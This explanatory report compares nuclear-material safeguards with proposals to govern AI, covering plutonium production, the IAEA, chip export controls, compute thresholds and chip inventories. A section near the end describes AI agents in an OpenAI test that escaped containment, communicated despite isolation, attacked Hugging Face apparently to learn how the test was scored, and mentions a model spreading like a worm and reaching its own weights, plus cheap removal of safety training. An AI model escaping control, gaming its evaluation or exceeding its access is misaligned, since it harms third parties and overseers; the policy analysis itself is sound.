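# Could AI be controlled the way nuclear materials are? Plutonium, espionage, and the seizure or destruction of AI systems

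## How nuclear materials are controlled, and what an AI system is made of

Proposals for nuclear-style control of artificial intelligence (AI) would govern the most powerful AI systems with the tools that states use on nuclear material: international inspectors, limits on who may hold the key ingredient, and penalties for violators. Leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for a similar approach in May 2023, and the UN Secretary-General backed the idea three weeks later. Such calls multiplied in 2026. In July of that year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their containment and reached the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A UN scientific panel, quoted in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, counted the escape among the clearest real-world warnings so far of a path to losing human control.

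The nuclear system rests on a physical fact. A bomb needs a material that is scarce, very hard to make, and possible to weigh.

### Fissile material and how states make it

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split, a process called fission. This releases a great deal of energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself. A reactor holds that average at one, while a bomb raises it well above one for a tiny fraction of a second. Materials that can sustain such a chain reaction are called fissile, and the main ones used in weapons are plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

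Natural uranium can't be used to make a bomb. Only about 7 atoms in 1,000 are uranium-235, and nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The two are almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by about 1%. Most modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in thousands of centrifuges, each of which passes on gas a little richer in uranium-235.

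A country that enriches uranium for its own reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making bomb material, and it can do the rest with the same machines. If a plant starts with 1,000 uranium atoms, 7 of them uranium-235, and loses none of those 7, removing 825 atoms of uranium-238 leaves 7 in 175, or 4%, which is ordinary power-station fuel. Removing 140 more leaves 7 in 35, or 20%, the level at which uranium counts as highly enriched. Removing another 27 leaves 7 in 8, close to the 90% that weapon designers prefer.

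Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so states make it in reactors, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and turns into plutonium-239 within days. In a process called reprocessing, workers then chop up the spent fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. This works because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but spent fuel is so radioactive that workers have to do it all by remote control behind thick shielding. A reactor suited to the purpose yields a little under a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so a small 25-megawatt reactor needs about a year at full power to make 8 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", meaning that it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from that amount.

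Making the nuclear material is the hardest part of building a bomb, so controlling the material goes most of the way towards controlling who can build one. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme of the Second World War, had spent roughly $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than four-fifths of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, while about 4% went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapons. Design was still difficult, and the plutonium bomb needed a full test before anyone trusted it. But the designers were sure enough of the uranium bomb that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without testing one first.

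### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN General Assembly in 1953. Eighty-one nations approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and the agency came into being the following July, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a 2023 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming. It also runs safeguards, a system of declarations, accounting, seals, cameras and inspections to detect whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons.

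Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official who wants something similar for AI, stresses that IAEA inspectors go inside the plants that handle nuclear material. Their work gives countries with no nuclear industry an assurance that none of them could have produced alone. The agency cannot seize material or shut a plant. When inspectors find a violation, its governing board can report the state to the UN Security Council, but governments decide on any penalty.

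The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, legally obliges most states to accept safeguards. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and get help obtaining it. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

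Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT); India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined it; and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The NPT does not require the five recognised powers to accept safeguards, though they voluntarily let inspectors into some civilian plants. The IAEA has therefore mostly inspected countries without nuclear weapons, which significantly limits its record as a precedent for inspecting the laboratories of the two leading AI powers.

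### Chips, training and weights

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT consists of a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training on scored tasks enable the model to answer questions or write software. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

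All this arithmetic runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers link together by the thousand in data centres. Compute is the processing power of these chips. People in the field measure the compute used in training by counting individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

Developers of frontier models now rarely publish their training figures, so the clearest example is an older model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Meta reported that it has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per fragment, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and matches Meta's own figure. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing roughly 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, training would take about ten weeks on 16,000 chips, or about 3,000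 years on one.

Those ten weeks of training produced a file of about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Running the model also takes far less hardware than training it. Meta supplied a compressed version that runs on one server with eight chips.

So making a model takes an industrial plant, but storing or moving it takes very little. A developer that keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet can also switch it off. In June 2026, according to Biometric Update, the US government directed Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. No one can disable it for everyone, because copies stay wherever people have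 put them.

A developer can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities without its file. In distillation, the developer trains another model on the stronger model's answers, and ordinary access to those answers may be enough.

Building a frontier model is only one way for a country to get capable AI. Countries can also use existing systems, or adapt open-weight models with rented compute and local data at modest cost, according to a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, reported in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). But very few places have the means to build frontier models. The Korea Times' opinion piece *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States at roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15% and the European Union at about 5%. It gives no source for these shares, so they are best taken as an order of magnitude.

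### Three things people mean by nuclear-style control

People who cite nuclear controls as a model for AI have at least three different arrangements in mind: an inspectorate, a treaty limiting who may build the technology, and an international monopoly. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, contains a rudimentary version of each in little more than a page.

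The best-known proposal is for an inspectorate. OpenAI's leaders thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find such projects. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. Projects below the threshold, including open-source ones, would not need licences or audits.

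The proposal goes further than its name suggests. The IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, but national regulators decide whether a reactor may run. An authority that could hold back the release of a model would have a power over AI companies that the IAEA has never had over power stations.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea on 12 June 2023, as Reuters reported in *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) describes his position more carefully, saying that he would be favourable to an agency "inspired by" the IAEA and meant to begin with an advisory body. In July 2026, Accascina proposed starting smaller still, with a standing UN unit that evaluates models. The laboratories would be invited to let it test their models voluntarily, as they already do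 in Britain and the United States. He concedes that neither Washington nor Beijing shows much interest in this, but answers that the prospects for nuclear safeguards looked just as poor in 1953. That answer is weaker than it sounds, because the safeguards that followed applied mainly to other countries.

It is unclear how much government support an inspectorate has. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries proposed an international agency to oversee frontier AI. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a survey of the proposals made around the UN General Assembly of September 2026, describes a declaration led by Finland and Norway, with more than 30 backers, that proposes only to explore whether a new institution is needed. If both describe the same initiative, it is safer to assume that the countries support only exploring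 the question.

A treaty limiting who may build AI systems would work like the NPT, setting who may have them, or how much capability is allowed, and leaving inspectors to check. OpenAI's leaders suggested a mild form, an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability may grow each year. They thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. The activist group PauseAI has nevertheless proposed a treaty to pause development worldwide, according to an essay in TIME, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, asks governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot. A major difference from the NPT is that such a ban would apply to everyone, whereas the NPT let five states keep their arsenals.

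The strictest option is an international monopoly, in which governments would give the dangerous work to a single body and forbid it everywhere else, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. This would simplify inspection, because any rival facility would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The closest idea in OpenAI's text is a project set up by major governments "that many current efforts become part of", but that would be a monopoly only if governments also closed down the efforts that stayed outside. None of the state proposals in Regroup Playbook's survey goes as far as a monopoly.

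Many recent appeals don't specify which of the three arrangements they favour. In the TIME article *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before, and call for the same with AI. Their call carries some weight because Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and Ahmet Üzümcü once headed the international chemical-weapons inspectorate, but the comparison alone fits any of the three arrangements. In an earlier statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders, Robinson asked for binding, globally agreed rules, which leans towards a treaty. According to *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (Lrytas, 2026), a Lithuanian news report, Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general, said in September 2026 that the world should regulate AI as it does nuclear weapons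 and that the United States and China must come to terms.

Guterres now asks for less than he did in 2023. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he called for a "principles-based" framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Such oversight could grow into an inspectorate, but principles alone would not be nuclear-style control in any of the three senses.

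Objections to controlling AI like nuclear materials are stronger against some arrangements than others. Regroup Playbook argues that nuclear-style verification is nearly impossible because AI is software that people can easily copy, modify and share across borders. This is a strong objection to having inspectors track every model, but a much weaker one to having them monitor chips and electricity. RSIS warns that any ordinary office could be a hub for criminal use of AI, which is true of running a model but clearly not of training one on 16,000 chips. At the Barbados summit, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. Her position conflicts directly with a treaty limiting who may build AI, but could be compatible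 with an inspectorate. A treaty needs inspectors, however, so an argument that showed inspection to be unworkable would also rule out the treaty.

Any arrangement governments choose will involve much the same tasks. Somebody has to decide what to control, then count and inspect it. Counting does little good if spies can steal the models and research secrets, or if a hostile state can kidnap or coerce the researchers who know how to build the models. Governments will also act unilaterally, so the designers of any arrangement have to anticipate when a state will take control of AI at home and when it will attack a rival's AI systems. Rival states have to find the terms acceptable. The steps also need a workable order, from crisis hotlines that could open soon to inspections that no AI power has yet agreed to.

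## Deciding what to control: does AI have an equivalent of plutonium?

Plutonium is well suited to regulation. It is scarce, hard to make and impossible to copy, and inspectors can weigh it and detect its radiation. A bomb needs at least a few kilograms, so inspectors can tolerate an occasional missing gram. Nuclear-style control of AI requires something in AI that shares enough of these properties for a rule about it to work.

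The four obvious candidates are the chips, the model weights, the algorithms (the design of a model and the method for training it) and the training data.

| Property | Plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Model weights | Algorithms | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes, hardly any in nature | Yes, though factories make more each year | Only while secret | Only while secret | Mostly not |
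| Hard to make | Needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant | Needs some of the world's most complex factories | Needs thousands of chips for weeks | Needs skilled researchers, but only once | Web text is easy to collect, expert-written material is costly |
| Physically detectable | Yes, by its radiation | Large sites yes, single chips no | No | No | No |
| Countable | By weight | By number and speed | Originals yes, copies no | No | By volume, a poor guide to value |
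| Impossible to copy | Yes | In practice, yes | No | No | No |
| Minimum amount | A few kilograms, fixed by physics | Large for a new frontier model, but falling for any given ability | One copy | One description | Large, but not fixed |

Only the chips look much like plutonium. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) came to the same view in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by rating the inputs to AI on four similar properties: whether outsiders can detect them, whether a holder can keep others from using them, whether anyone can measure them, and how few suppliers there are. They rated chips high on all four. They rated data and algorithms no higher than medium on any, and finished models high only for the small number of suppliers. Skilled people also rated lower than chips, partly because nobody has a reliable way to measure talent. These ratings are the researchers'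 judgements rather than measurements, but the gap between chips and everything else is wide enough to withstand considerable disagreement about individual ratings.

### Why chips come closest

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia designs more than 90% of the GPUs in data centres. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips that factories produce for outside customers, and Samsung made the rest. Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, which took decades to develop. The nuclear supply chain is less concentrated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, restricts trade in equipment that has both civilian and weapons uses, and each item on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

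Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A rule aimed at such sites would not affect ordinary computing, since fewer than 1 in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were AI chips for data centres. Whoever holds a chip can also deny others access by disconnecting them, whereas anyone can use a published algorithm.

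Sastry and colleagues compare making chips to mining and milling uranium, and training a model to enriching it. They admit the comparison is inexact, because a chip does the processing. That makes a chip more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

A country that gives up its plutonium has no bomb, because the plutonium is part of the bomb, but a developer that surrendered its training chips would still have the model's weights and could run them on a handful of other chips. Chip controls therefore affect who can make new models but do little to limit who has existing ones. Training also does not use chips up. As with centrifuges, output depends on the number of machines multiplied by the time they run. Nuclear specialists use this to estimate a country's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one weapon,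 and a regulator could estimate something similar for a cluster of chips.

### The case that AI has no plutonium

Many specialists think AI is too different from nuclear materials to be controlled in the same way. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) stress that nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect even in tiny amounts. They argue that AI is software with uses everywhere, and that open-source releases make it difficult or impossible to contain. They grant that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers, but give this little weight because AI's applications are so widespread.

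The guest essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) takes chips more seriously. It describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which can work only while its members hold something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. The essay argues that chips come closest to such an input but fall short. They leak to China despite export controls, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. Better algorithms can partly replace them. If models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, a country has little need for the best chips.

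AI Frontiers also contrasts the value of the two technologies. A country either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude one transforms its standing, whereas the value of AI rises gradually. A regulator of AI therefore has to choose a threshold where there is no natural one. The essay includes a possible exception for superintelligence, if it gave its creator a lasting lead. Many advocates of nuclear-style control are worried about superintelligence in particular, so the argument is stronger against controlling AI in general than against their proposals.

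The two main replies both narrow the claim. Sastry and colleagues would control only industrial quantities of chips and leave small-scale computing alone. They accept that chips, which are not radioactive, are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers only training that uses thousands of specialised chips. He finds the supply of high-end chips more concentrated than that of uranium and its processing equipment, but sees no counterpart in AI to the stray particles that reveal an enrichment plant. He concludes that, with enough preparation, checking compliance would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. That would take a lot of preparation, including developing ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets, which engineers had not yet done when he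 wrote.

Another dispute is over whether peaceful and military uses can be separated. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree that both technologies need finite physical inputs. But they think nuclear control had an advantage that AI lacks, because a country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium. The uses of an AI system can't be separated this way, since a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

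The line between civilian and military nuclear material is blurry. The same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and some countries separate plutonium for use as reactor fuel. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay. Governments settled it through long political and technical bargaining, and in principle they could do the same for AI. But nuclear negotiators had a fixed scale, because uranium enriched to 90% is as useful for a bomb today as it was in 1945. AI's closest equivalent is training compute, and the capability that a given amount of compute can produce changes every year.

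### How many chips a fixed capability needs

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 13 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Outside estimates put the largest models of 2025 at roughly this size, but developers rarely publish the number, and the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training takes 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds. Finishing in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would require about 160,000 chips.

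The count of 160,000 chips assumes the speed Meta got from the H100, around 40% of the chip's theoretical peak. Sastry and colleagues assume 30%, which would raise the count to about 215,000. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, is more than twice as fast and would cut the count by more than half. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip, so 160,000 H100s need about 205 megawatts, plus power for cooling and networking.

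Now suppose that another developer wants to match this model three years later. The compute it needs depends heavily on how fast researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects several measurements. For image recognition, one team found that the compute needed for a fixed result fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of 1.7-fold a year. Another found that it halved every nine months up to 2022, or 2.5-fold a year. For language models, a company claimed in 2022 to match OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 for a tenth of the price. That is about threefold a year, though part of the saving may have come from cheaper computing. The high case used here is sixfold a year, which is faster than any of these.

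| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after three years (FLOP) | H100 chips for 90 days | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 205 MW |
| 1.7-fold | 1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 41 MW |
| 2.5-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 13 MW |
| Threefold | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 | 8 MW |
| Sixfold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 750 | 1 MW |

With 32,000 chips, the second developer would still need an industrial site that inspectors could probably find, but 750 chips would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. A developer willing to wait a year instead of 90 days would need fewer chips, only about 1,500 at the threefold-a-year rate.

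Legal thresholds become outdated in the same way. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set reporting duties for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer could match the model in the example while staying below that threshold after about 18 months, or after about 11 months if it falls sixfold. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and at the threefold rate a developer could get below that threshold after about three and a half years. A regulator can lower the threshold, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing it at least once a year. But each reduction covers more companies and universities doing harmless work, so eventually the regulator must either police a large part of the computing industry or let some dangerous training go undetected.

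The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen this way. A bare sphere of plutonium-239 sustains a chain reaction at about 10 kg. Designers can use less by compressing the metal or surrounding it with material that reflects neutrons back in, and the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg. Eighty years of further work have not cut the amount 27-fold, let alone done so every three years, so the IAEA can keep using 8 kg as its benchmark.

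Frontier models may need more chips even as the number needed for a fixed capability falls. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of better efficiency: more developers can reach a given capability (the access effect), and every developer can reach a higher capability with the same money (the performance effect). The companies with the most chips also benefit from the performance effect, so they have reason to keep buying. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. At that pace, a successor to the model in the example would need 64 times the compute after three years, or about ten million H100s drawing 13 gigawatts. Faster chips would reduce the number needed, and developers may run out of money before they reach that scale.

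So controls on the largest sites could continue to cover the newest capabilities while older ones spread to smaller, uncontrolled sites. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the delay to prepare, for example by having the most advanced models find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. A delay of a few years would help much less with capabilities of that kind.

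### Export controls as denial

The United States has tried to deny China advanced chips since October 2022, and its export controls are the closest existing equivalent to a nuclear-style embargo on AI. They cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips, just as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts exports of nuclear equipment as well as nuclear material. But the chip controls are essentially one country's policy, and the US government has changed course on them more than once.

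In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January. Officials had previously refused such exports by default, but now judged applications case by case. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied. The stronger Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three unnamed people, the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

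Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. By then about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Beijing itself was holding back imports to push Chinese companies towards domestic processors. A government that expects to make its own chips has a reason to refuse foreign ones, whereas no government that wanted a bomb would turn away plutonium. AI Frontiers had predicted roughly this effect, that export controls encourage the other side to find substitutes.

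The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could do the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP job in about 24 days. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express, and with that many the job would take four years. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, by 2029 the same 10,000 chips could produce a model matching the original in under two months.

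Chinese developers can also rent chips that stay abroad. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. On 16 November the US government published a rule against such access. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the rule as the government's latest step to limit the use of American chips for training China's best models. The rule covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires export licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling.

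It is hard to say how much the controls have achieved. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes the president of the Chinese company Tencent as saying that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", so the loss of rented chips clearly hurts. China has only about a fifth of the computing power of the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that match the shares The Korea Times printed without a source. But American companies have spent far more on data centres, so the controls do not account for the whole gap.

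The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the finding holds up, the embargo failed to keep the best hardware from the companies it targeted. The patterns cannot show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad. The controls seem to have made computing scarcer and more awkward for Chinese developers without keeping them from building strong models, though nobody knows how much stronger those models would have been otherwise.

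### Published weights cannot be recalled

Governments can take fissile material back. In 1994 an American team packed up about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, with that government's agreement, and flew it to Tennessee. Governments can't do the same with a model's weights once a developer has published them. Pilz and colleagues call the spread irreversible, and Sastry and colleagues accept that it has no obvious nuclear parallel. Knowing how to design a bomb has rarely been enough to build one, because the builder still needs fissile material. But anyone with moderate expertise and a few chips can run published weights without paying to train the model.

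Publishing a model can therefore undo chip controls much faster than better algorithms can. In the threefold case, the number of chips needed for training took three years to fall from 160,000 to 6,000, whereas anyone who downloads a trained model needs none from the day it is released. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the frontier were free to download. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which it claimed could rival the leading closed models, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1, a model of the same type. The lag between closed models and downloadable ones varies with the test and the developer, and there is no settled figure for late 2026. These cases suggest planning for a lag of several months to a year.

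Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but these safeguards do not last long once a model's weights are published. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The same attack worked on a closed model that OpenAI let customers adapt, so keeping weights private is not a complete defence.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, opposes simply restricting open-weight models. Many countries have no chips suitable for training, and he expects users who lose access to move to informal channels and less regulated suppliers. He would rather build safeguards into chips to check what people run on them. This approach would control hardware, the one input that has some of plutonium's properties. But it would do little about chips already sold, and small models now run on ordinary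 home computers.

### An AI system can act by itself

Unlike plutonium, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with computer tools) may not stay where people put them. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills before they escaped in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

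Nuclear safeguards are designed to detect the diversion of material, but nobody had diverted anything here, since OpenAI was using its own models in its own test. An inspector could have counted every chip in the building and found the records in order. A reactor accident is a closer nuclear comparison. Such accidents are mainly the responsibility of national safety regulators, who set rules for design and operation.

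Sastry and colleagues had written more than two years earlier that a model might one day pursue goals its developer never intended and spread through computer networks like a worm. They added that the danger could be greater inside an AI company than outside it, because a model there might be able to access private code and even its own weights. Control over chips would still help somewhat, because whoever runs the data centre can cut the power if they notice in time and no copy is running elsewhere. But a system modelled only on safeguards would have no rules for how developers contain the models they are entitled to have.

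### What scholars use the nuclear comparison for

Hatz (2025) thinks that critics misunderstand the purpose of the nuclear comparison when they drop it altogether because of differences like these, as they often do. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, she reviewed 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, which she found by searching academic databases and the web.

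The literature covers the years around 1945, when scientists and governments first faced the bomb, as well as great-power rivalry, international agencies and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. The work on domestic regulation is fairly new and the most optimistic. Researchers who discuss an "IAEA for AI" mostly stress its limits, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software that changes quickly.

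Hatz finds that scholars use the comparison in three ways that do not depend on the technologies being alike. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence and stability, to describe how rivals behave. They also draw warnings from it. The American plan of 1946 for an international monopoly failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and rivals could react the same way to a proposal that froze one country's lead in AI. Finally, scholars use the comparison to widen the range of ideas that people will take seriously, since governments once discussed handing atomic energy to an international body.

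Her strongest point is that the differences between nuclear materials and AI can be instructive. The IAEA uses a fixed figure of 8 kg for plutonium, but no number of chips could play the same role for long, so any limit on compute needs an expiry date. Learning this from the nuclear rule is more useful than either copying the rule or dismissing it.

However, her review cannot show that the nuclear comparison is more instructive than others, because she included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history. Klyman and Piliero mention a list of 55 analogies for AI compiled by researchers at Cambridge, and suggest that aviation, medicines and biological research may be at least as instructive. They are probably right in the case of the Hugging Face attack, because regulators in those fields have long experience of products that go wrong in the hands of their lawful owners.

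## Counting and inspecting AI chips as inspectors count nuclear material

An agreement to limit AI chips depends on governments knowing how many chips each country has and where they are. IAEA inspectors have tracked plutonium and uranium since the 1960s, with a routine much like a stock audit. The operator of a plant declares what nuclear material is in it, and inspectors check the declaration against what is there.

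### Keeping the accounts

A state under safeguards tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has, where the material is, and how the plants that handle it are laid out. The central document, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), is an itemised list for each plant. It gives the material's type, quantity, exact location and form (such as pellets, powder or gas), and any change since the last list. The first list records the opening stock.

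Even a false declaration can help inspectors, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Baker gives the example of Syria, which told the IAEA it had bought large amounts of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals. But according to the shipping documents, the barite was for filtering acid. The agency concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor.

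During the year the plant records everything that arrives and leaves, and at the end it measures its whole stock again. Inspectors then calculate the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 115 kg. It should have 405 kg left. If it measures 403 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Someone could have stolen the plutonium, but it could also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements could be slightly off. Inspectors check whether the gap is too big for measurement error to explain. This test is weak at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could hide the loss of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

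Krawec proposes a hardware inventory report as the equivalent for AI. The operator of a data centre would list every chip in the building, along with the memory, networking and cooling equipment, and send the list confidentially to an international body. The accounting is easier than for plutonium because chips can be counted individually. A data centre that opens with 90,000 chips, receives 15,000 and sends 5,000 for destruction should have 100,000. If only 99,000 are there, measurement error cannot explain the gap, though bad record-keeping might. Krawec still rates the idea's feasibility as low today because no international body has the power to demand such reports.

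Counting everything repeatedly is expensive, so the IAEA puts tamper-evident seals on containers of stored material and points cameras at them. If the seals are intact and the footage shows nobody touching the material, the last count still holds. This would work just as well for chips in a warehouse. It would be harder in a working data centre, where technicians often open servers to replace faulty parts and the cameras would record many legitimate repairs.

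Inspectors also need to confirm that each chip they examine is the one on the list. The IAEA tracks fuel assemblies by serial number, and chips could carry serial numbers too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a more secure method that would identify each chip by tiny manufacturing differences, but it needs more research.

The best place to start a list of chips is the factory. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023, according to a count Ansari cites. Arms control has a precedent for watching such sites: the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other station about 30 people outside missile assembly plants, who checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors at a chip factory would have to rely more on production records.

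Baker sketches the rules that a chip treaty would need. Each state would report the location, specifications and identity of every advanced chip, and of the machines that make them. It would keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, warehouses and destruction sites, or briefly in transit between them. This restriction would make inspection much simpler, because a large stock of these chips anywhere else would be a violation regardless of how they were being used.

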